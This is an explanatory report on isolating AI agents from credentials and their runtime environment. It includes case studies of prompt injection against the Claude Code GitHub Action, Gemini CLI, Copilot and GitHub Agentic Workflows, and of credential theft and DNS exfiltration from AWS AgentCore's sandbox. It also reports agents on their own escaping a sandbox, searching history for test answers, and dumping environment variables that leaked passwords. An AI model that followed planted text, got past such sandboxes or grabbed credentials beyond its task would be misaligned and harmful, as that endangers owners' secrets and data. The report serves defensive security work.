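# Isolating AI agents from the data they query and from their own runtime environment

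## What an agent's environment contains and what the agent can reach

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool call and reads the result until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. Its tools may run shell commands, query databases, edit files or send messages. Isolating an agent means setting up the machines and permissions around the model so that neither a stranger's text nor the model's own errors can make those tools do harm. This is hard because the agent often works on a machine that also holds passwords, settings and the program that supervises it. A company that lets an agent query its customer records has to protect both the records and the systems that query them.

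The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model. It runs the loop, routes tool calls, applies policy and keeps the log. The *sandbox* is a restricted execution environment in which the agent's commands and generated code run. The *runtime environment* of a running process is everything it can see of its setting: files, other processes, network services, its identity, and its environment variables (named values that a process receives when it starts). Developers often use those variables to pass *credentials*, which are the keys, tokens and passwords that prove identity to another system. The agent's *configuration* is the stored instructions, permissions and settings that determine how it behaves.

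### One request from start to finish

An online shop might ask its agent why returns rose in March and request a chart. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop that open-source agents run, and the shop's request would follow much the same path.

1. The harness receives the question and builds the prompt. It joins standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from the agent's memory and the question itself into one text.
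2. The model reads that text and produces a structured tool call, here a query on the returns table.
3. The harness parses the call, checks it against policy and runs the tool. The tool logs in to the database with a credential and fetches the rows.
4. The harness appends the rows to the same running text and calls the model again. The model now writes a short program to draw the chart, and the harness sends that program to the sandbox.
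5. The sandbox runs the program and returns a picture. The model signals that it has finished, and the harness delivers the answer.

The model only produces text. The harness uses tools to act on some of that text, then adds the results to the model's input.

Credentials tend to be stored in files and environment variables. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists the usual files: the .env files where developers keep API keys and database passwords, and the login files that cloud and code-hosting tools leave in a user's home directory. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that sandboxed processes often inherit such secrets from the developer's machine even when the task doesn't need them.

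Configuration usually sits in files too, some in the home directory and some in the project folder where the agent works. These files can hold plain-language instructions, lists of permitted commands, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically when certain events occur. They can also name the servers that connect the agent to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. According to NVIDIA, hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, even when the agent can edit the files that define them.

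Where logs and memory are stored varies more. In its guide to sandbox agents, OpenAI advises developers to keep audit logs with the harness, outside any container, but its agents' memory files are stored in the sandbox's workspace by default. Most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues surveyed write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. They separate persistent state, such as instructions and permissions, from ephemeral state, such as session history and tool output, but a memory update can copy tool output from one run into a file that shapes every later run.

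### Why any text may steer the model

In the fourth step, the database rows went into the same text as the shop's instructions. If a customer had written in a comment field that the agent should refund every order, the model would have read that sentence alongside its real task. *Prompt injection* is text, placed in material the model reads, that causes it to follow an attacker's instructions.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command.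 A language model has no separate slot for input. It takes in one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token from everything before it, so the same computation handles the shop's instruction and the customer's comment.

Developers can mark the untrusted part of the text, or train the model to prioritise instructions from certain positions. Both measures make attacks harder, but the model's response to a marker is a learned tendency. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which untrusted data passes for trusted data because the model mistakes inexact copies of the markers for real ones. These attacks contain no planted instructions, and they worked against defences that stop planted instructions.

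How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the model and on how many times the attacker can try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results from another test for the later Claude Opus 4.7, where the success rate was about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. *INFUSE* (2026), which included older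 and smaller models, reports an average success rate of 19.6%. These tests use different attacks and define success differently, so their results cannot be read as a trend. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes from a similarly mixed set of studies that current defences reduce the risk only partly.

### Borrowed authority

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises assuming that an attacker can mislead it and limiting the consequences. A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

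The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users ran a common compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had a licence to write in its home directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the output file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Hardy preferred a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. A user would then have to give the compiler a token for the output file, because a file name alone would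 not give access to it.

The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the shop's permission to query records and perhaps to issue refunds, and it works from text that customers wrote. A programmer can rewrite a compiler so that each request carries the right authority, but can't reliably tell whose words led a model to make a particular tool call.

The remaining option is to give the agent less authority to misuse. The principle of *least privilege* is that every program should "operate using the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer, 1974, quoted in Seamons, 2017). For the question about March, that might mean a database account that can only read the returns table. David C relays a stricter rule for agents, which is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the shop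 could not let one agent read customers' comments and issue refunds in the same run, which is safer but less useful.

### Reading, changing and using

An agent can read its own environment, for instance by printing its environment variables, and change it by editing settings, memory or logs. It can also use access that is already set up there, such as an open connection to a messaging service, without seeing the password.

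Pirch and colleagues tried all of these on four open-source assistants: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They kept to recommended default settings where possible and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three trials. Environment variables and stored credentials leaked only from OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. More assistants were vulnerable to tampering, with attacks altering the configuration of two and the log files of three. All four sent unauthorised messages to outside contacts. A sandbox can hide a password, but an assistant needs to send messages to do its job, and none of the four effectively limited whom the agent could write to. A credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests, has the same limitation. The agent never holds the credential but can still make any request that the broker approves.

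Such acts can begin with an attacker's text or with the agent's own attempt to finish a task. Anthropic gives examples of both. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to get the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the instructions, a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect.

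In other cases there was no attacker. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code catches about 83% of such overeager actions before they execute. Limits in the environment apply whether or not an attacker prompted the action. If a credential never enters the sandbox, for example, code in the sandbox cannot send it anywhere.

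### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls files, memory and devices. Other programs request its services through system calls. A flaw in the kernel can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Sandboxes therefore differ most in how much of the host's kernel the code inside can access.

| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What code must defeat to get out | Overhead, according to Anthropic |
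|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | The kernel, and any files the rules permit | The kernel, or a gap in the rules | Very low |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel; files, processes and network appear as a separate view | The kernel, or a loose setting | Low |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, through a limited set of calls that gVisor itself makes | gVisor, then the host's kernel | About none for pure computation, 2× for simple system calls, up to 10–200× for heavy opening and closing of files |
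| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The processor and the software that runs virtual machines | That software | High as a class, though Firecracker can start in under 125 milliseconds with under 5 MiB of extra memory |

gVisor is an ordinary program that plays the part of a kernel. When code inside asks for its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. A microVM goes further and runs a complete kernel of its own. Code inside it cannot address the host's kernel directly, as *SideKernel* (2026) explains, and would first have to break out through the virtual machine monitor, the program that presents virtual hardware to the guest. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which leaves less to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives that as one reason for choosing it. Firecracker also starts fast enough for every job to have its own machine, and it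 lets the host decide exactly which communication channels the guest gets.

Practitioners do not fully agree on the ranking. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" when correctly set up, while NVIDIA considers gVisor's guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation. A separate kernel is not always enough. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports three escapes by a cyber-specialised OpenAI model from an ordinary virtual machine, and none from Firecracker. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) places the supervising program outside anything the agent might break, because an agent that compromises its supervisor can bypass the policy and alter the logs.

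Isolation also depends on which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the user's machine. To isolate those too, users have to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a wider process sandbox.

### Reach

Code can also do damage without escaping its sandbox, and gVisor's developers write that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture." gVisor's *Security Model* counts every possible interaction between a malicious program and the rest of the system as attack surface, including interactions with services the program is allowed to contact. If one of those services is exploitable, an attacker doesn't need to break the sandbox.

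The *reach* of a component is the set of things it can read, change or call, directly or through another component. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the direct part a domain, defined as the set of objects that a principal, meaning a user or program with permissions, can currently access directly. Starting with a component's domain and repeatedly adding the domain of every component in the set, until nothing new appears, gives an upper limit on its reach. The actual reach may be smaller because a component in the middle may reject some requests.

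An example system has four components: the shop's sandbox, a reporting service, the customer database, and a folder that outside suppliers can open. A network rule lets the sandbox contact the reporting service and nothing else. The reporting service queries the database under its own account and saves finished reports in the folder. The sandbox's domain therefore has only one member, but its reach includes the reporting service, the database, and the folder.

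If the service accepts any query and any file name, code in the sandbox can make it copy the whole customer table into the suppliers' folder without contacting either the database or the folder. The network rule still works as written, and the reporting service is the confused deputy. If the service offers only three fixed reports, the code can reach only those reports. The code's reach can also grow without any change to the sandbox. If an administrator gives the reporting service an account on the payroll system, the code may be able to reach payroll too. Hardy's compiler went wrong in this way, since its code was correct until someone added the licence.

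Besides making calls, an agent can extend its reach by reading a credential, which gives it access to whatever that credential opens. Changing a file can also give the agent the powers of any program that later runs or trusts that file.

Anthropic encountered this problem in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork's network rule had to permit Anthropic's own API for the product to work. A third party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder, through the permitted API, to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function behind it. The API's domain is still approved, but a proxy now passes requests to it only if they carry the session's own token.

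## How the Claude Code GitHub Action exposed its own process environment

On 5 June 2026 Microsoft described a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, a program that runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on GitHub projects. In workflows that outsiders could trigger, a stranger could post a public issue (a bug report or request) containing text that led the agent to reveal the project owner's API key. Anthropic had expected such attempts and had stripped the secrets from the agent's shell commands, but the tool that reads files ran in another process, which still held them.

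### What a workflow runner receives

GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. A developer writes a *workflow*, a file of jobs for GitHub to run when a given event occurs in the project, such as someone opening an issue or proposing a code change (a pull request). GitHub runs each job on a *runner*, usually a virtual machine that lasts only as long as the job. Most jobs do routine work such as testing, building and publishing software.

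Much of that work needs credentials. According to Microsoft, a runner may receive cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services, along with the project's files and the text of the issue or pull request. GitHub also issues a short-lived token that lets the job act on the project. A job that runs an agent needs a key for the model provider, because the harness must authenticate each call to the model.

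Workflows commonly pass such secrets as environment variables. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* explains that variables stay in memory, which keeps the secrets off the disk, and considers this reasonable when only the owner's code runs in the container. A test script does the same thing on every run, so a comment on an issue can't make it print its variables, but an agent with the same access chooses its next step from text that strangers may have written. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), by default everything in a job belongs to a single trust domain, and every process on the machine can see the secrets in variables and files.

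Many projects run agents this way. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action.

### How a process reads its own variables

When one program on Linux starts another, it passes the new program a list of environment variables. By default, the new process gets a copy of its parent's whole list, but the parent can pass a shorter one.

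Linux also presents information about running processes as files in a directory called /proc. These files aren't stored on disk. The kernel generates their contents when a program reads them. The file /proc/self/environ contains the environment variables that a process received when it started, and "self" refers to whichever process is reading the file. Two processes that open the same path can therefore get different contents.

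A process needs no special privilege to open this file, and it can usually read the variables of other processes under the same user account too. If a program deletes a variable after starting, the file normally still shows the original list. To keep a secret out of the file, the parent process has to start the program without that secret in its environment.

### Two tools in two processes

The Claude Code Action is a wrapper around Anthropic's agent software. It reads the GitHub event, fetches the issue or pull request, builds the prompt, connects any MCP servers, and then calls the agent software, which runs the agent loop. The harness process holds the Anthropic key because it calls the model.

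The harness runs each of the model's shell commands in a separate process. In workflows that people without write access can trigger, the Action automatically removes the secrets from that process's environment variables. It can also run the command under Bubblewrap, which restricts the command's view of the machine. This restriction matters as much as removing the secrets, because a command that could see the harness process might read the harness's variables instead of its own.

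The Read tool, which returns the contents of a file, ran inside the harness process instead of starting a new one, so neither protection applied to it. A shell command that read /proc/self/environ would have returned the shortened list of environment variables, but the Read tool returned the harness's own list, which included the key. Reading a file seems safer than running a shell command, which may be why the Read tool had weaker isolation.

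Microsoft's researchers confirmed the flaw in a laboratory workflow with the protection for shell commands switched on. They planted a malicious prompt, and the agent opened the file and returned the key. Two other defences should have prevented the leak. Claude is likely to refuse to reveal a credential it has discovered, and GitHub's secret scanner redacts known credential formats from logs and comments. Both depend on recognising a key, and the planted prompt bypassed them. Depending on the workflow's settings, the key could then leave in a web request, a comment or the job's log. An attacker could check beforehand which of these routes were available by reading the workflow file, which is public in a public project.

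The researchers first gave a frontier model a foothold on the runner, but an hour of automated probing from the shell found nothing. They then gave the model the source code of the Action and the agent software, directed its analysis themselves, and found the flaw.

### The fix and the routes it left

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The Read tool can no longer open some files under /proc. Ordinary code enforces this restriction, so it holds even if an attacker fully controls what the model requests. But the harness process still has the key, so blocking paths protects it only if the list covers every path to the key and no other tool can reach the key.

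In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported a separate flaw in the same Action. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* describes how the agent read its process's environment variables and wrote them into the issue, where the attacker could collect them. The variables included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with full write access to the project. Anthropic's own repository for the Action ran the same workflow, so an attacker could have altered the Action, which thousands of projects use. Anthropic fixed the core of the problem within four days and added further protections through the spring. Attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfiguration by the time RyotaK (2026) published the details in *Poisoning Claude Code* in June.

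Google's and GitHub's agents had the same weakness as Anthropic's. In April, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack pattern called "Comment and Control" that worked on all three companies' agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the attacks. A pull request title made Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review run commands and publish credentials as a "security finding". Comments on an issue made Google's Gemini CLI Action reveal an API key. GitHub's Copilot Agent followed instructions in a comment that human readers could not see, but only after a person assigned the issue to it.

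All three companies confirmed the findings and paid the researchers between $100 and $1,337. Anthropic disallowed one command, which lists running processes. Google added warnings to its agent's system prompt, and GitHub classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan objects that, after the first two fixes, the agents still kept powerful tools and secrets in the same runtime that handles strangers' text. Guan had not fully tried to defeat Anthropic's fix, so the view that the attack still works in principle is a judgement about the design, though later events support it.

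In August, at the Black Hat security conference, researchers showed how an issue posted to Anthropic's own repository could again expose GitHub and Anthropic credentials. This time the data left the agent's environment through a web destination that Claude Code approved in advance. Anthropic issued several patches along the way, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* lists all Claude Code versions before 2.1.163 as affected, a range that includes the release with the May fix.

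Removing a secret from a process's environment variables does not protect it if the agent can read another copy. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attack scenarios five times each on real workflows in throwaway GitHub projects. At least one high-severity attack succeeded against agents from each of the four providers they tested. Some of these attacks worked because a pull request could include its own instruction file for the agent. In the case most relevant to the Action's defences, the sandbox and network limits stopped three simple attempts to steal a credential. Another attempt succeeded because the routine step that copies the project onto the runner had also saved the job's GitHub token in a settings file.

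Simulated tests tend to miss leaks of this kind. Isbarov and colleagues examined 69 possible attack channels, of which 14 worked on live runners. They also tested the same channels on three established benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. AgentDojo classed 10 of the 14 working attacks as safe, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu classed all 14 that way. The simulated shell had no saved token to find. None of the three benchmarks was designed to model a runner, but a developer who relied on them could approve a workflow that leaks.

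NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's agents to test them, found tokens in similar places: project repositories, shell histories, login files and environment variables. Another source on cloud machines is the metadata service, which provides credentials over the network. Blocking outside connections did not always help, because the testers could often get the agent to reveal secrets in its chat replies. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a dedicated secrets manager and letting only the process that needs a secret fetch it, and only when needed.

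### How GitHub moved the key out

Every call to the model requires the key, so Anthropic cannot delete it from the job and has to move it to a process that the agent's tools cannot read. GitHub published such a design on 9 March 2026, before Microsoft reported the flaw. The design is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot on GitHub Actions. The design's stated goal is for agents to have "zero access to secrets".

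The design divides the job among several containers on the runner. One contains the agent and its built-in tools. The agent sends its model requests to a proxy in another container, and the proxy adds the API key and forwards them. A gateway in a third container holds the credentials for MCP servers and starts each server in its own container. The proxy and the gateway both act as credential brokers. A firewall lets the agent contact only approved domains.

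If a planted issue led this agent to open /proc/self/environ with any tool, the file would show the variables of the agent's own container, which do not include the model key. Keeping the key out of the container prevents any attack in which the agent reads it from its own process, and GitHub does not have to guess which files an attacker might try.

Other secrets on the runner are harder to protect, because coding agents need the compilers and programs already installed there. GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and utility. It shows the agent a read-only view of the runner's file system, with empty layers over selected paths. GitHub's *Security Architecture* documentation describes a version that gives the agent read and write access to the host's home directory, where cloud tools often leave login files. The design therefore still depends partly on a list of files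 to hide, and a cloud login left by an earlier workflow step is safe only if GitHub or the workflow's author has hidden or removed the file.

As is usual with a credential broker, the proxy does not stop hostile code in the agent's container from making model calls at the owner's expense. GitHub warns in its documentation that the proxy "should not be treated as a separate caller-authentication boundary" against code already running there. The code cannot, however, take the key and keep using it after the job ends, which an attacker could do with the key in Microsoft's test.

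GitHub handles writes to the project separately. The agent's job has read-only permissions, and its proposed posts and changes go into a buffer. After the agent exits, fixed filters check the buffered items against the workflow's rules, which might allow comments but no code changes, or at most three pull requests. The filters also look for secrets and unwanted links. A second AI agent, with no write access, then inspects the results for leaks and malicious code, and can stop the workflow. Separate jobs with narrow write permissions post what remains only after these checks. The fixed rules and split permissions are sturdier than the second agent's inspection, because that agent uses the same kind of model as the agent it checks, and NVIDIA's testers routinely got past checks made by a model.

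Noma Security found that this arrangement can still leak private data. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the exploit, which Noma named GitLost. Instructions in a public issue led an Agentic Workflow to publish, in a public comment, data from a private repository that the agent could read. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, which is fair, since its owner had given an agent that answers strangers access to private code. But the attacker did not need a key, and a filter that looks for tokens is unlikely to recognise ordinary private text.

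GitHub has also added a control on what the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that can withhold issues and comments based on their authors' relationship to the project and the vetting they have had. The system does not have to detect malicious wording, which attackers can keep disguising by rephrasing.

### The Agents Rule of Two

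GitLost combined untrusted text, private data and a public outlet. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a rule for such combinations. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- **A:** it "can process untrustworthy inputs";
- **B:** it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data";
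- **C:** it "can change state or communicate externally".

A session here means one run with a fresh context window, the text that the model works from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Microsoft recommends a stricter form of the rule to users of the Claude Code Action, in which a workflow should never have all three properties at once.

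The workflow in Microsoft's test had all three properties. It read text written by a stranger, its process held an API key, and it could send text out. Under Meta's rule, it could run unattended only if one of those properties were removed.

| Property given up | What the workflow could look like | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent handles only issues and files from trusted authors | Nothing, unless a trusted author passes it on |
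| B | The agent answers strangers' issues on a public project, with no secrets or private code in reach | Produce false or unwanted comments |
| C | The agent reads strangers' issues and private code, and a maintainer approves anything it posts | Mislead the maintainer |

Property B covers private data as well as credentials, so the rule also forbids the GitLost workflow, which a design that only hides secrets would allow. Meta lets an agent change configuration partway through a session if the change blocks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems.

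Human approval is the weakest of these options in practice. Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it. Isbarov and colleagues point out that when a workflow needs a maintainer's permission to start the agent, giving permission brings back the full exposure. A maintainer who approves the finished output at least sees what is about to be sent out.

The Rule of Two limits the worst results of prompt injection, and Meta lists agents' own mistakes among the threats it does not address. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported such a mistake in November 2026. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. Udinmwen mentions no attacker. An assistant that reads only its owner's trusted code has properties B and C at most, so the rule would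 let it run unattended.

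## How Amazon's AgentCore sandbox exposed the agent's cloud credentials

Code on a cloud machine doesn't always need to find a stored key, because the machine can request one from the cloud provider. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building and running agents, works this way. Its Code Interpreter tool runs programs that an agent writes, such as one that calculates statistics from a spreadsheet. Each session runs in its own Firecracker microVM, and customers could choose a network setting called sandbox mode, which AWS originally described as "complete isolation with no external access". In 2025 and 2026, three security companies showed that code in this mode could obtain credentials that worked elsewhere and send data out, without breaking out of the microVM.

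### How a virtual machine gets an identity

Programs in the cloud often call other cloud services, such as storage or databases, and must prove their identity on each call. A developer could store a permanent key on the machine, but anyone who stole a copy could use it until someone revoked it. AWS instead lets the customer assign the machine or service a role, which is an identity with a list of permissions, and issues temporary credentials for that role. AgentCore calls this role the *execution role*, and it determines what the code may do in the customer's AWS account.

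The machine collects the credentials from a *metadata service*, which answers questions about the machine at a fixed local address. A program that reads a file from S3, Amazon's storage service, would go through these steps:

1. The program asks the metadata service for the role's credentials.
2. The metadata service returns an access key, a secret key and a session token, all of which expire together.
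3. The program signs its request with them and sends it to S3.
4. S3 checks the signature and the role's permissions, then returns the file or refuses.

In the first step, the metadata service accepts the program's request because it comes from inside the machine, but Code Interpreter is designed to run code that its owner has never seen. Blocking internet access doesn't help, because the request doesn't travel over the internet. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* confirms that the credentials are available in every network mode to "any code or actor running inside the VM".

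In the fourth step, S3 by default accepts a valid signature from any computer. Someone outside a closed network can therefore use credentials obtained by code inside it, as long as they receive the credentials before they expire.

### Credentials in the ordinary output

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes how the cloud security company obtained an agent's credentials from AgentCore's sandbox in 2025. Code in sandbox mode could use S3 but could not connect to AWS's identity service. Since the code reached S3 through its normal interface, the role's credentials had to be available somewhere in the machine. The metadata service supplied them, but AgentCore rejected code that contained either of two strings from that service's address. Sonrai's researcher wrote the request without either string and received the credentials, which gave access to the identity service from a computer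 outside the sandbox.

The attacker here is a person or program that is allowed to run code in the interpreter but has fewer permissions than the interpreter's role. The credentials came back in the program's output, which goes to whoever submitted the code, so no hidden channel was needed. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* later found the same arrangement in four AgentCore environments, where a single permission was enough to read a role's credentials without involving the agent's model or its guardrails.

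Such theft is also hard to notice because AWS does not log interpreter runs by default, and it records anything a thief does with the credentials under the interpreter's name.

AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the role's permissions. It then published the documentation page quoted above, which advises customers to restrict the role to specific storage and to give it no more privileges than the people who can invoke it. Where an agent's needs are predictable, Sonrai suggests replacing the interpreter with fixed functions that accept only certain parameters.

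### Name lookups that left the closed network

An attacker who has only planted text in a file does not see the interpreter's output, so they need another way to get data out. BeyondTrust (2026) found that they could use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

A program that needs a domain's address queries a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for many machines. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to a name server controlled by the domain's owner. The owner therefore sees the name the program looked up, even if the program can never connect to the address it gets back. The program can send data out in the name, and the owner can send a reply back in the address.

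BeyondTrust first tried to connect from sandbox mode to an outside server. The connection failed, but the DNS lookup arrived. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, so the researchers planted instructions in a spreadsheet. When an agent put the spreadsheet's text into its prompt, the model wrote the attacker's program into the code for the interpreter. That program received commands and returned results only through lookups. It could use the role from inside the sandbox to open the customer's storage, so it didn't need to steal the credentials. The researchers copied out sample customer records, API keys and revenue figures.

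BeyondTrust had set up the target and its role, so the demonstration shows that the channel worked but not how often real agents would run such a program. An attacker could also open the same channel without prompt injection by compromising one of the more than 270 third-party packages included in the interpreter.

AWS changed its position several times. It received the first report on 1 September 2025, deployed a fix on 1 November, and had rolled it back by 17 November because of unspecified "other factors". In December it decided to change the documentation instead, although it rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. When BeyondTrust published the findings on 16 March 2026, AWS stated that its services were "operating as expected" and that sandbox mode resolved names so that S3 would work. The documentation now described "limited external network access". On 15 April AWS closed the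 channel. The sandbox needed some lookups for S3, but that doesn't explain why it performed them for every domain. The April fix blocked outside names while leaving S3 available.

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, had found the same leak independently and reported it on 17 November. It published the work in *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) on 7 April, before the final fix. The researchers found the leak after noticing that the metadata service returned not only credentials but also a web address for uploading AWS's own logs to S3. The machine had to look up a domain name to use that address, so they tried unrelated names, and those worked too. The upload address carried its own authorisation, which let any code in the machine write to one location in AWS's internal storage. AWS called this expected behaviour and said it had limited the address to logging.

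Unit 42 combined the leak with a finding like Sonrai's, that code in the sandbox could read the role's credentials. The code could then send them out through DNS lookups, so the attacker no longer had to see the program's output. Unit 42 adds that customers who trusted the word "sandbox" often gave these interpreters powerful roles they would never have given to one with internet access.

### What a session token prevents

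Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service answered a single plain request. A newer version of the service requires the caller to first obtain a session token through a different type of request, then include that token in later requests. This token only protects access to the metadata service and is separate from the one that comes with the role's credentials.

The extra step defends against server-side request forgery, an attack in which the attacker gets a program to fetch an address the attacker chooses. For example, if an agent has a tool that fetches and summarises web pages, an attacker could give it the address of the metadata service, and the tool might return the role's credentials as if they were the text of a page. The newer metadata service would reject that request, because such a tool typically lets the attacker choose only the address and can't make the special request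 for a token or attach the token afterwards.

Code already running inside the machine can carry out both steps, so the requirement does little for Code Interpreter, where Unit 42 considers credentials equally available under either version. It does help AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent's own program and is not meant to run strangers' code.

On 14 February 2026 AWS made the token compulsory for all newly deployed agents and let customers switch off the old version on existing ones. The requirement also covered Code Interpreter and the browser tool for customers new to these services, but for existing customers those tools accepted both versions by default. That April, Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*) tested a new interpreter and found that the metadata service refused the old type of request but still issued a token to code running inside the interpreter.

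### Roles that covered the whole account

The harm from a stolen or misused role depends on its permissions. AWS provides a starter toolkit that can create an agent's role automatically. In a second article, Unit 42 found that this role's permissions applied to every resource of a given type in the customer's account, although the agent needed access only to its own. An agent with the default role could download other agents' software images, read and alter their memories, invoke them, and run code in any interpreter in the account.

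The last two permissions give the agent access well beyond what its own role allows. Each interpreter runs under a separate role, so an agent that isn't allowed to read a database could run code in an interpreter that is allowed to. This makes the interpreter a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

To access another agent's memory, an attacker still had to include the memory's identifier in the request. The researchers used the default role to download another agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it, so keeping the identifier secret did not protect the memory.

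BeyondTrust found that the default role also gave access to all the account's S3 storage, its databases in another AWS service, and every secret in AWS Secrets Manager. Developers can easily give an interpreter such a role by mistake, because several parts of AgentCore accept the same roles but need different permissions. For example, a gateway may need to fetch secrets, but an interpreter does not.

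AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing. The warning helps only if developers read it and then write a narrower role themselves, which is work the toolkit was supposed to save them.

### What remained open after the fixes

When Gebala tested sandbox mode on 26 April 2026, after AWS's changes, lookups of outside domain names failed. The names of four AWS services still resolved, but only S3 accepted a connection. Gebala infers that AWS made the change before Unit 42 published on 7 April, but according to BeyondTrust's dated record, AWS made it eight days after that publication.

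AWS recommends a third setting, VPC mode, to customers who need complete isolation. It uses a virtual private cloud, a network whose rules the customer sets. Gebala built one with no route to the internet and found that code in the interpreter could still look up outside domain names, because AWS's resolver forwards the lookups. Gebala did not set up a name server to confirm that data would arrive, but BeyondTrust had already shown that such lookups can carry data. AWS offers a DNS firewall to block them, and had mentioned it to Unit 42. After Gebala added one that permitted only AWS names, the outside lookups failed.

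Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, written after the April fix, reports another gap in sandbox mode, which let the interpreter read and write S3 storage belonging to other organisations. Any AWS customer can use S3, including an attacker. The researcher placed commands in an outside storage area, and code in the sandbox collected them and wrote back the results. This gave the same remote control as BeyondTrust's lookups and was easier to build.

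The interpreter didn't need an execution role for this, because it could use storage that was open to the public or a web address that carried its own authorisation. Gebala had suggested limiting the role's permissions as the defence against theft through S3. Sonrai's result shows that a narrow role reduces what code can steal from the account but doesn't stop it from sending out a file that a user has uploaded to the session.

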